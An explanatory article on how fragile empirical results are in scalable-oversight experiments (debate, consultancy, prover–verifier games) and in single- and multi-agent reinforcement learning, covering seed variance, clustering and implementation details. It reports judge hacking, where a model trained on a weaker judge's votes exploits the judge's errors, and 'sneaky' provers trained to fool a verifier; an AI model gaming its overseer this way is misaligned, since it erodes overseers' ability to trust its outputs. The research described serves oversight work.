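# How fragile are empirical results in scalable oversight and multi-agent safety training?

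## What an oversight experiment measures and where its noise comes from

Scalable oversight is the attempt to give accurate feedback to an AI system on work that its supervisor cannot fully check. The supervisor may be a person reading a long scientific report, or a small language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write text) grading the work of a larger one. Developers commonly tune language models on human ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this tuning teaches a model to sound truthful without necessarily making it truthful. Most proposals for scalable oversight therefore use AI systems to help with the checking.

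### Debate, consultancy and prover–verifier games

The best-known proposal is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two AI agents against each other. The agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The hope is that honesty wins because refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Later experiments vary the setup, and many use a language model as the judge. In some, the experimenter assigns each debater an answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a proposer–critic version, in which one model writes a solution and argues for it, and a second model agrees or disagrees.

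Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge for one answer. In Michael and colleagues' version, that answer is wrong half of the time. Elasky and colleagues use an "open" form, in which the consultant argues for the answer it came up with itself. A consultant who must defend an answer it would never have given can be a weak baseline, making debate look better than it is.

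A test of either method needs questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not. Michael and colleagues used questions about long science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. This difference in access is called information asymmetry.

A prover–verifier game trains the checker as well. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran one on grade-school mathematics. A small verifier model first learns to predict which solutions are correct. A larger prover model then learns to write solutions in two roles. The "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that do so. The verifier then trains again on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats. Kirchner and colleagues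 note that their procedure can be viewed as adversarial training of the verifier, part of a broader family of methods in which a model trains on inputs or opponents chosen to make it fail.

### Training on a judge's reward

Some oversight studies only give instructions to models that are already trained. Others train the models by reinforcement learning. In this process, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

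Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). One model writes a solution to a mathematics problem and then, as critic, writes a short objection to it. A weaker judge model, whose weights never change, reads both and votes. The experimenters sample the judge's vote eight times. If six votes favour the solution, the writer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

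This loop never uses the correct answer. The reward measures the judge's approval, so training strengthens whatever raises approval, including tricks that exploit the judge's errors. Exploiting the judge's errors this way is called judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues saw it when they trained a model on the judge's votes without a critic. The reward kept rising while the answers became less accurate, which they could detect only because they had set the correct answers aside for evaluation.

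### Judge accuracy, judge MCC and performance gap recovered

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth. It is easy to read and it can mislead, because a judge that gives the same verdict every time scores well whenever that verdict is usually right. Suppose a judge rules on 100 answers, of which 80 are correct:

| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 76 (true positives, TP) | 16 (false positives, FP) |
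| Judge rejects | 4 (false negatives, FN) | 4 (true negatives, TN) |

The judge is right 80 times out of 100. A judge that accepted everything would also be right 80 times. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or judge MCC, uses all four cells:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here that is (76 × 4 − 16 × 4) / √(92 × 80 × 20 × 8), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Now take a judge that accepts 64 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy is again 80%, but its MCC is 0.51. (For a judge that accepts everything the formula divides by zero, and by convention the score is 0.)

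Performance gap recovered measures how far a method moves a result from a baseline towards a ceiling, calculated as (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline). It comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of large models trained on the labels of smaller ones. In the debate experiment of Kenton and colleagues, the baseline was training on the judge's votes without a critic, with a peak accuracy of 0.7263. The ceiling was training on the correct answers, at 0.7730. Debate reached 0.7474, which recovers 0.0211 of the 0.0467 gap, or 45%. Because both differences are small, this percentage is sensitive to small changes in accuracy. It would have been 24% if debate's accuracy had been one percentage point lower, and 67% if it had been one point higher.

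### One study from start to finish

A team that wants to know whether debate training produces more accurate mathematics answers than training a single model on the judge's approval must first choose the models, the wording of every prompt, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the number of training steps and a word limit for the critic. These choices aren't random, but another competent team would choose differently, and some of the choices decide the outcome. When Kenton and colleagues tried debate without a word limit, the critic wrote long messages and won on almost every problem.

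Training then introduces randomness. A number called the seed fixes the order of the training questions and the randomness in the model's attempts. Because the model learns from its own attempts, small chance differences can grow. A style of argument that happens to win early becomes more frequent, and so collects more reward. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights. The team must also choose whether to test the last saved version of the model or the one that performed best during training.

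The team tests a sample of the questions it could have asked. The model's output is partly random, so it may solve a problem once and fail it on the next try. A model judge can be inconsistent in the same way. Human judges differ in skill, and a study recruits only a few of them. Michael and colleagues had 19 people to debate and judge. The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, but the best judges in another group of 19 might not have done as well. Finally, the team chooses which score to use and which runs to count, then subtracts one protocol's score from the other's.

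### The variance of one measured accuracy

The chance part of this story fits in one line. Let R be the number of training runs, Q the number of test questions and N the total number of sampled answers. Let B be the between-run standard deviation, D the spread in difficulty between questions, and S the spread between repeated answers to the same question. Then, approximately,

variance of the measured accuracy = B²/R + D²/Q + S²/N

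The second and third terms correspond to the decomposition for a single fixed model in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) gives a fuller version for reinforcement learning, with a further term because different runs do better on different test cases.

In a simple case from Miller, the model's chance of solving a question is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes D² 833 and S² 1,667 in squared percentage points. Three points is a realistic value for B. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had coding agents try to improve a small language model, and most of its standard deviations over three training seeds were between one and three points. The largest was 6.9, though three seeds give only a rough estimate. The standard error in the last column is the square root of the sum, and is roughly how far a measured accuracy typically falls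 from its long-run average.

| Runs | Questions | Answers | B²/R | D²/Q | S²/N | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Adding questions to a single run cannot bring the error below three points, because the first term does not depend on Q. Four runs on 200 questions give a slightly smaller error than one run on 200,000.

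The difference between two protocols' scores has more run-to-run noise than either score alone. Testing both on the same questions cancels much of the variation in question difficulty, but the runs are separate, so their variances add. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points and each protocol is run once, the difference has a standard error of √(9 + 9), or about 4.2 points, even with unlimited test questions. A four-point advantage for debate could therefore come from the random seeds alone.

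In practice, too, the choice of training seed can affect results more than the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the training seed, in which results varied roughly twice as much as the ±3.4 points implied by the size of the test. In Reveron-Fonseca's study of small agents in a grid world, testing each trained agent three times instead of once reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a five-point gap only from 43 to 36. But the balance depends on the measure. When Reveron-Fonseca scored each run only on whether the agent had learned the task, 76% of the variance between seeds was evaluation noise, and repeated tests halved the number of seeds required.

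Rerunning a test on the same questions doesn't show how much the scores depend on which questions were chosen. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning them would show no variation, but a different 100 questions would typically move each score by about five points. Collecting more answers per question reduces only the sampling variance, S²/N. In Miller's example, a second answer to every question cuts the combined question and sampling variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

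A study with one run per protocol cannot estimate B, the variation between runs, so error bars computed from its questions omit it. Studies usually stop at one run because of cost. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes retraining large models with new seeds as too expensive and proposes using the variation among the last saved versions within a single run instead. This measures how much one run fluctuates near its end, but not how much the final results may differ between runs.

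### Clustered samples and the design effect

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but they often come in groups that share a story, a judge or a run. Answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, so each additional question from the same group adds less information than an unrelated question would.

The design effect measures how much precision an average loses because measurements are correlated. It is the average's true variance divided by the variance calculated as if every measurement were independent. For groups of equal size m, with correlation ρ between measurements in the same group, it equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If 20 judges each decide eight debates, and verdicts by the same judge correlate at 0.1, the design effect is 1.7. The average of the 160 verdicts is then about as precise as an average of 94 independent ones.

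On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 9.3, so DROP's 9,622 questions on 588 passages give about as much precision as 1,030 independent questions.

Oversight studies have the same structure, with several observations coming from one story or question. Michael and colleagues say their main analysis treats debates as independent, although they drew several questions from each story and held several debates on some questions, so they add robustness checks. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that they counted several answers to one question as independent trials, which makes their stated 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak accuracy overconfident.

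A training run is also a cluster, and the easiest one to overlook. In the table's second row, any two answers from the same run correlate at only about 0.004. But all 2,000 answers share that run, so the design effect is about 8, and the answers provide only as much evidence about the training method as roughly 245 independent answers would.

### Same code, fresh run, other choices

People who ask whether a result "holds up" may be asking whether the same code gives the same number again, whether a new run or a new sample of questions and judges gives the same conclusion, or whether the conclusion would still hold under other reasonable experimental choices.

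Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world study found a result that was reproducible and consistent across seeds but depended largely on the choice of baseline. The study compared an agent with memory to one without. Repeating six training runs with their original seeds reproduced the final weights bit for bit. Across 30 seeds, the agent with memory was ahead on 29 and tied on one, with an average lead of 25 percentage points. Reveron-Fonseca then enlarged the memory-free network to match the other agent's and told it how many steps of the episode had passed. With these changes, the gap on new maps was 3.3 points. Most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing the time step, and running more seeds of the original comparison would not have revealed this.

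Agreement between repeats can therefore make a result look more reliable than it is. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings by language models. Repeated ratings with one model and one prompt had a reliability between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single rating was 0.74 once other acceptable prompts and models counted as sources of error. Because the data are simulated, they show that the two figures can differ, but not by how much they differ in practice. For real systems, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that the data sample, the starting weights and the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) all shift benchmark results markedly.

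A different prompt can also change the size of an effect without changing its direction. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy for one pair of models on programming problems, using a score that averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers. Debate's advantage was 14.0 points with their main prompt and 7.3 with a simpler one.

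## Deep reinforcement learning: changing only the seed, the settings or the code

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by reward. Most evidence about how much its results vary comes from video games and simulated robots, where a training run takes little enough compute to repeat a hundred times with a single change. These studies often use old Atari video games and tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo. The MuJoCo tasks include Hopper, Walker2d, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged body learns to run. An agent's score in one game, or one attempt at a task, is the total reward it collects, known as the return.

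The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2021. They changed how the field reports its results more than they changed the variation itself.

### Ten runs split into two fives

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, tuned the algorithm TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) on HalfCheetah and then trained it ten times, changing only the seed. They randomly divided the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average return during training. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter within the groups, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) present the same demonstration, with the same t and p, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. The two papers share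 authors, so this is one experiment reported twice rather than a replication.

The p-value is meant to be the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. Chance is the only possible cause here, since all ten runs came from the same program with the same settings. Henderson and colleagues write that varying the seed can "create statistically different distributions", but both groups come from one distribution by construction, so a small p-value in this experiment is a false positive. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a sound test would produce a false positive in about one in twenty such comparisons.

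Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. A test that assumes only that the runs are interchangeable ranks the observed split among those 126. The smallest possible p is 1/126, or about 0.008, which occurs when the five best runs are all in one group. The published p of 0.0016 therefore requires further assumptions. The t-test adds the assumption that returns are normally distributed, but the published numbers don't fit that test either. With five runs in each group, t = −9.09 corresponds to a p of about 0.00002.

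The mismatch arises because Islam and colleagues averaged the test results over the entire learning curves. Points along a curve are not independent, since a run that leads after 2,000 iterations usually still leads after 2,100. A gap that lasts throughout training is therefore not much stronger evidence than a gap at one point.

The t value is also oddly large. Even when ten typical draws from a bell curve are sorted into the best five and the worst five, t is only about 4.2. To reach 9, the runs would have to form two tight clusters that happened to match the random split, or the test's data points would have to be something more numerous than runs. For another comparison in the same paper, Islam and colleagues applied the t-test to "sample rollouts" (individual episodes). If they did so here, they made the clustering error by treating many episodes from one run as independent measurements.

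Although the p-value does not hold up, the plot still shows that two five-run averages of the same algorithm, differing only in their seeds, can look like results from different methods. One split cannot show how often this happens, and the same procedure on Hopper gave an unremarkable result (t = 2.22, p = 0.18).

The risk grows when researchers can choose among runs. Islam and colleagues point out that several known codebases include a search for the best random seed, and Henderson and colleagues cite papers that report only the top few of their trials. Even without selection, five seeds may say very little. In Henderson and colleagues' results on Walker2d, an algorithm named ACKTR scored 44% higher than one named DDPG, with a 95% interval from 81% lower to 112% higher. The noise also depends heavily on the pairing of algorithm and task. On Hopper, five runs put TRPO's mean return between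 2,854 and 3,076, and DDPG's anywhere between 607 and 2,370. (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer turned the question of how many seeds a comparison needs into a statistical power calculation in 2018.)

### Published rankings that changed with more runs

Some of the apparent variation between seeds is variation in a single trained agent's scores from one episode to the next. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained agent play 100 episodes without further learning. On some games, all ten agents had much the same spread of scores, so an experimenter who sampled only a few episodes from each would have seen differences between seeds that weren't there. But on Space Invaders, the scores formed two separate peaks only when Clary and colleagues pooled the agents, which points to real differences between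 runs.

Averages hid much of this. Agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) on the game Breakout had a mean score of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2. If that error covers all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of single-game scores was about 100 points. On Q\*bert, agents trained with the A2C algorithm had a mean score of 2,425, which was one of their least common scores because each agent tended to do either much better or much worse. Running more test games takes little compute and would reveal this pattern.

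Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how such noise had affected published comparisons. Their main case was Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent can learn from only two to three hours of play. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from each 100 to see what a study of the usual size might have reported.

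Researchers usually summarised this benchmark by the median score across games, which varied a great deal between small sets of runs. Two published rankings looked wrong. The algorithm OTR had a higher published score than DER, but judging by the 100 runs, DER may be better. A third algorithm, CURL, also appeared to beat DER, but only because it was scored differently. CURL's developers used a protocol that picks out maximum scores, while the usual practice is to average the scores at the end of training. The highest of ten equally good but noisy measurements lies about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, so the two kinds of score are not comparable. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, its score was far above CURL's published result.

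Estimating the median score on Atari 100k takes closer to 50 or 100 runs than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be plenty. When Agarwal and colleagues compared separate sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm, SPR, the medians could still differ by up to 20%.

Other benchmarks had similar problems. On six simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly improved on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often a run of the newer method beats a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game. For a number of published improvements, the estimate was between 50% and 70%. A method that wins 60% of these single-run comparisons may still be better on average, but that is a much weaker claim than the papers made. Agarwal and colleagues also found overlapping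 confidence intervals in many of these comparisons, but overlap doesn't prove that two methods are equal. Showing that would require a confidence interval for the difference between them.

Studies continued to use few runs because of the computing time required. Five standard-length runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of computing on one graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommended ways of reporting uncertainty that work with three to ten runs, rather than asking everyone for 100. Their main recommendation was the interquartile mean with stratified bootstrap intervals.

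### The spread between runs in 2026

That advice caught on, and the confidence interval around the interquartile mean is now one of the most popular uncertainty measures in the field. According to *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026), it has also hidden how much performance varies between runs. The interval shows how precisely a study has estimated the average, so it shrinks as runs accumulate, even though the spread between runs does not. Someone who intends to train only once, as most people training a large model do, needs to know that spread.

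Tanaka and Mahmood measured variation between seeds by training PPO and SAC, two common algorithms, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. On a task called pendulum-swingup, about 30% of PPO runs failed outright while the others learned. At that rate, the chance of having no failed runs is 34% with three seeds (0.7 cubed) and 17% with five. The standard deviation summarises such results badly. Here, the range within one standard deviation of the mean did not include the failed runs. Across both algorithms, only about 32% of the result distributions were compatible with a bell curve.

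Tanaka and Mahmood compared four algorithms by measuring the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the possible score range. Over 21 tasks on which every algorithm learned something, the gap averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, the steadiest of the four. In their examples of ordinary supervised training, such as image classification, it never exceeded 5%. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, a gap of 29% means that two runs differing only in their seeds could easily end up 200 points apart.

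Seeds matter most when the expected gain is small, and some differences are large enough to show despite the variation between runs. On five Atari games, Tanaka and Mahmood compared DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, with its successor Rainbow. Both varied a lot between runs, but Rainbow's near-worst runs did better on average than DQN's near-best ones (49% of the score range versus 28%). A researcher with a single run of each would almost always have picked the better algorithm.

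The spread also depends partly on the code. Tanaka and Mahmood made a small code change that rescaled the signals inside PPO's networks, and PPO's results then varied less from run to run. The same change to SAC left the spread about the same or increased it.

### One algorithm, several codebases

Researchers often compare a new method with someone else's implementation of a baseline. Henderson and colleagues tested how much the choice of implementation matters by running TRPO from three public codebases with the same settings and five seeds each. The ± values are standard errors.

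| Codebase | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

On HalfCheetah, the gap between the original TRPO code and the OpenAI Baselines version is about six standard errors, so seeds are unlikely to explain it. The ranking of codebases depends on the task, since OpenAI Baselines came last on HalfCheetah and first on Hopper. The choice of codebase also affects comparisons between algorithms. PPO from OpenAI Baselines scored 2,201 ± 323 on HalfCheetah. It beat TRPO from the same codebase by 2,000 points but the original TRPO code by only 262, which is less than one standard error of the difference.

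Settings could have effects just as large. PPO's return on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61 when Henderson and colleagues replaced its policy network, which had two layers of 64 units, with one that had layers of 400 and 300. With the larger network, each update changed the agent's behaviour about 33 times as much, so other settings, such as the learning rate, probably needed to change too. Henderson and colleagues don't conclude that large networks are bad for PPO. Changing one setting while keeping the rest fixed can make a workable choice appear to fail.

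### How PPO and TRPO differ on paper

Both algorithms train a policy network, which gives the probability of each action, and a value network, which predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. After collecting a batch of experience, the algorithm computes each action's advantage, A, which is roughly the reward that followed minus the reward the value network predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

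These estimates are only reliable near the current policy, so a large update can ruin the agent. TRPO sets an explicit limit on how far the action probabilities may move in one update. PPO gets a similar effect more cheaply. It computes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one, and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" forces ρ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, and ε is 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective. Raising it further brings no more gain, so the algorithm has no reason to do so. For some years the usual explanation of PPO's better results was this clipping.

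### Reward scaling, value clipping and advantage normalisation

The standard PPO implementation contained other features that the PPO paper mentioned only in passing or not at all. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) listed nine of them in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* and called them code-level optimisations.

Reward scaling divides every reward by the standard deviation of a running total in which older rewards count for less. The total is R(t) = γR(t−1) + r(t), where r is the new reward and γ is a number slightly below 1. If the standard deviation is 50, a reward of 10 becomes 0.2. As the agent improves and the total varies more, the same event in the game may produce a smaller scaled reward. Henderson and colleagues tested a simpler version in DDPG, multiplying all rewards by a constant, and found large effects that were inconsistent across tasks and constants. Islam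 and colleagues got much higher returns on HalfCheetah without rescaling, although earlier papers had reported 0.1 as the best multiplier.

Value clipping limits how far the value network's predictions move. Ordinarily, training minimises the squared error between the network's prediction and a target. With clipping, the program also computes the squared error for the prediction clipped to within ε of the old one, and uses the larger of the two. Suppose the old prediction was 10, the target is 12 and ε is 0.2. If the new prediction is 11, its squared error is 1, but the clipped prediction is 10.2, with a squared error of 3.24, so the program uses 3.24. Slight changes to the network's weights don't change that number, so this example stops affecting the weights until the next round.

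Value clipping and reward scaling therefore interact. A clipping limit of 0.2 is very tight when value predictions are in the hundreds and loose when scaling brings them close to 1. A team that copied the clipping but left out the scaling would have a different algorithm, though its program and the original would both fit the published description of PPO.

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch average from every advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation. For example, advantages of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This makes the size of the update predictable, but the action with an advantage of 2 becomes less likely, even though it did better than expected, because the others in the batch did better.

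### How much of PPO's advantage came from the code

Engstrom and colleagues also built PPO without the code-level choices and TRPO with them, to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of those choices. They trained at least 80 agents for each average, so seed noise is small here.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, plain | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with code-level choices | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
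| PPO, plain | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with code-level choices | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between standard PPO, which includes the extra implementation choices, and plain TRPO, which does not. PPO scores higher on every task in that comparison, and its lead on Hopper is 470 points. That lead falls to 99 points when neither algorithm has the extra choices and to 47 when both do, so the code accounts for most of the gap. On Humanoid, TRPO with the extra choices beats standard PPO by 224 points.

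Engstrom and colleagues' results suggest that code-level details mattered at least as much as the algorithm on all three tasks, and that the original comparison couldn't have revealed this. Their own numbers don't support their stronger conclusion that the core algorithm has no significant effect once the code-level choices are equal. On Walker2d, PPO still leads by 242 points when both algorithms have the code-level extras, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The comparison also gave TRPO some help, since they searched for its best combination of extras while PPO kept its standard set.

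They also removed the clipping of ρ from PPO and retuned the remaining settings. Returns fell by 13% on Walker2d and 6% on Hopper, and rose slightly on Humanoid. Clipping evidently helped somewhat, but far less than people had believed.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, widened the search to more than 50 choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. Sampling all the choices at random produced agents that hardly learned, so the team grouped choices that were likely to interact and randomly varied one group at a time, keeping everything else at settings known to work. For each value of a choice, they then checked how common it was among the best 5% of configurations and how well the good configurations that used it performed.

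One of the most influential choices, though papers rarely mention it, was to give the last layer of the policy network smaller starting weights, so that the untrained agent acts in much the same way whatever it observes. This raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Value clipping made results worse at every threshold tested. Normalising advantages within each small batch made little difference, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still lists it among the PPO details that matter.

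Other choices had no single best value. Rescaling the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues had found that a related form of scaling helped on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they had switched off value clipping for this experiment and the earlier study had not, which would mean that the effect of one implementation choice can depend on another.

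All of this evidence comes from small networks that control simulated bodies, and the ranking of the choices may not hold for other kinds of training. The practical lesson has spread within the field. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats the implementation as part of the algorithm, so the name "PPO" alone does not identify what a study ran.

### When several agents learn at once

A single agent learning a fixed game faces a fixed task. When two agents learn together, each is part of the other's task. Whenever one changes its behaviour, the rewards for the other's actions change, and what the other has learned may no longer be true.

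A small game from *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this. Players A and B each choose one of three actions, and both receive the amount in the table.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| A plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A plays 3 | 11 | −30 | 0 |

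The highest payoff is 11, which requires A to play action 3 and B to play action 1. Suppose both players start by choosing at random. A's three actions then average 3.7, −7.7 and −6.3, so A moves to action 1. B's average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so B moves to action 3, and they get 5. With A playing action 1, B does better with action 2, which raises the payoff to 6. A then does better with action 2 as well, which raises it to 7. They stay there because neither can gain by moving alone. A's action 3 averaged badly at the start because B was still exploring, and once B has settled on action 2, it gives −30.

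In Papoudakis and colleagues' experiments, the players repeated this game 25 times per episode. Four of the nine algorithms scored exactly 175, or 7 per round, with all five seeds. Independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns on its own and treats the other as part of the environment, averaged 195 with a spread of 67.8. The paper labels this spread a confidence interval, but if it is a standard deviation, five runs scoring 275, 275, 175, 125 and 125 would give these figures. Those scores would mean that two pairs of agents found the best outcome of 11 per round, one pair settled for 7 and two for 5, with only the seed differing between runs.

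Learners with opposed interests may never settle on a strategy. Two players of rock-paper-scissors who keep switching to whatever beats the other's last move will cycle through the moves indefinitely. A rising win rate is also harder to interpret than a rising score in a fixed game, because the winner may have improved or the loser may have got worse. Two agents that train together count as one run, however many games they play, because their results depend on each other.

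Papoudakis and colleagues compared their nine algorithms on 25 cooperative tasks and found that none was best overall. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, a multi-agent version of PPO scored 49.4 and QMIX, which learns how to combine the agents' separate value estimates, scored 0.3. In a game of tag, QMIX scored 31.2 and the multi-agent PPO scored 18.5. Five seeds were too few to detect many of the smaller differences, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that two algorithms are equally good. On one map of a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft, the best algorithm averaged 18.6, which was not significantly different in a t-test from others' averages of 17.1, 16.5 and 15.3.

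Beliefs about which algorithms work well with multiple agents have also depended on how researchers ran them. Researchers long made little use of PPO in this setting because they thought it needed too much experience. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that PPO matched or beat the favoured methods in many cases across four testbeds, with minimal tuning and no domain-specific changes. It also identifies the implementation details and settings this performance depends on, so a group that used different ones could easily have confirmed the old belief.

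Incomplete reporting made such discrepancies hard to trace. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), examined 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Published scores for QMIX on the same StarCraft map differed widely, and some of the differences remained after Gorsane and colleagues matched the papers on game version, training time and every other detail the papers mentioned, so something unreported was affecting the results. Tests that remove one component at a time were rare in the early years, but by 2021 roughly 60% of papers included them.

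The choice of tasks could change a conclusion without any new training. Gorsane and colleagues took the original StarCraft data, which covered 14 maps with five runs per algorithm, and confirmed that QMIX beat a simpler method, VDN. When they kept only six maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), a common selection in the literature, QMIX's lead disappeared and VDN seemed to learn faster. There are 3,003 ways to pick six maps out of 14, and at the time papers were not required to use any particular set.

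Gorsane and colleagues propose a default protocol of ten training runs per task, a fixed set of tasks chosen by the benchmark's designers, and publication of the code and raw results. Their protocol covers only cooperative tasks, as do the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues and the more recent *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025). Debate and prover–verifier games set the players against each other, so none of this work directly estimates how much results in those games vary from run to run.

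## Does the same fragility appear when language models are trained by reinforcement?

The agents in the video-game and robot experiments started with random weights. A language model learns a great deal from text before reinforcement learning begins, which could make that later training steadier.

The training method also differs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer to a mathematics or coding problem and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In oversight experiments, a judge replaces the program. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), keeps PPO's clipping but has no value network. It samples several answers to the same question and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.75, so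 a correct answer has an advantage of 0.25 and a wrong one has −0.75 before the division.

### Why training might be steadier, and why it might not

Runs that share a capable starting model have less to discover. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links success to whether the base model, before reinforcement learning, already gives enough probability to the desired behaviour. Suppose GRPO samples 16 answers per question. If the base model solves a question on 5% of attempts, there is a 56% chance that at least one of the 16 is correct, so every run soon has something to learn from. If it solves the question on 0.1% of attempts, the chance falls to 1.6%, and which run finds a correct answer first depends largely on luck.

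Training is also often short, and many studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-32 correction has 262,144 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6%. One might expect models that start from the same weights and can change only a little to end up similar.

But rewards can be noisy, especially when they come from a model judge, and some popular tests of mathematical reasoning have only 30 or 40 questions. Large training systems also use one program to generate answers and another to update the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

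### One finished model, tested many times

Small tests alone can produce large swings in scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), AMC 2023 (40) and MATH-500 (500), changing only the seed that controls how a trained model samples its answers.

The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between evaluations, but 15 can't be a standard deviation. If a model answers 30 questions independently, its score has a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points, which occurs when it has a 50% chance of getting each question right. The largest AIME 2024 value in the paper's results table is 8.9. Fifteen points is more plausible as the gap between a model's best and worst evaluations, which is still enough to reorder most rankings.

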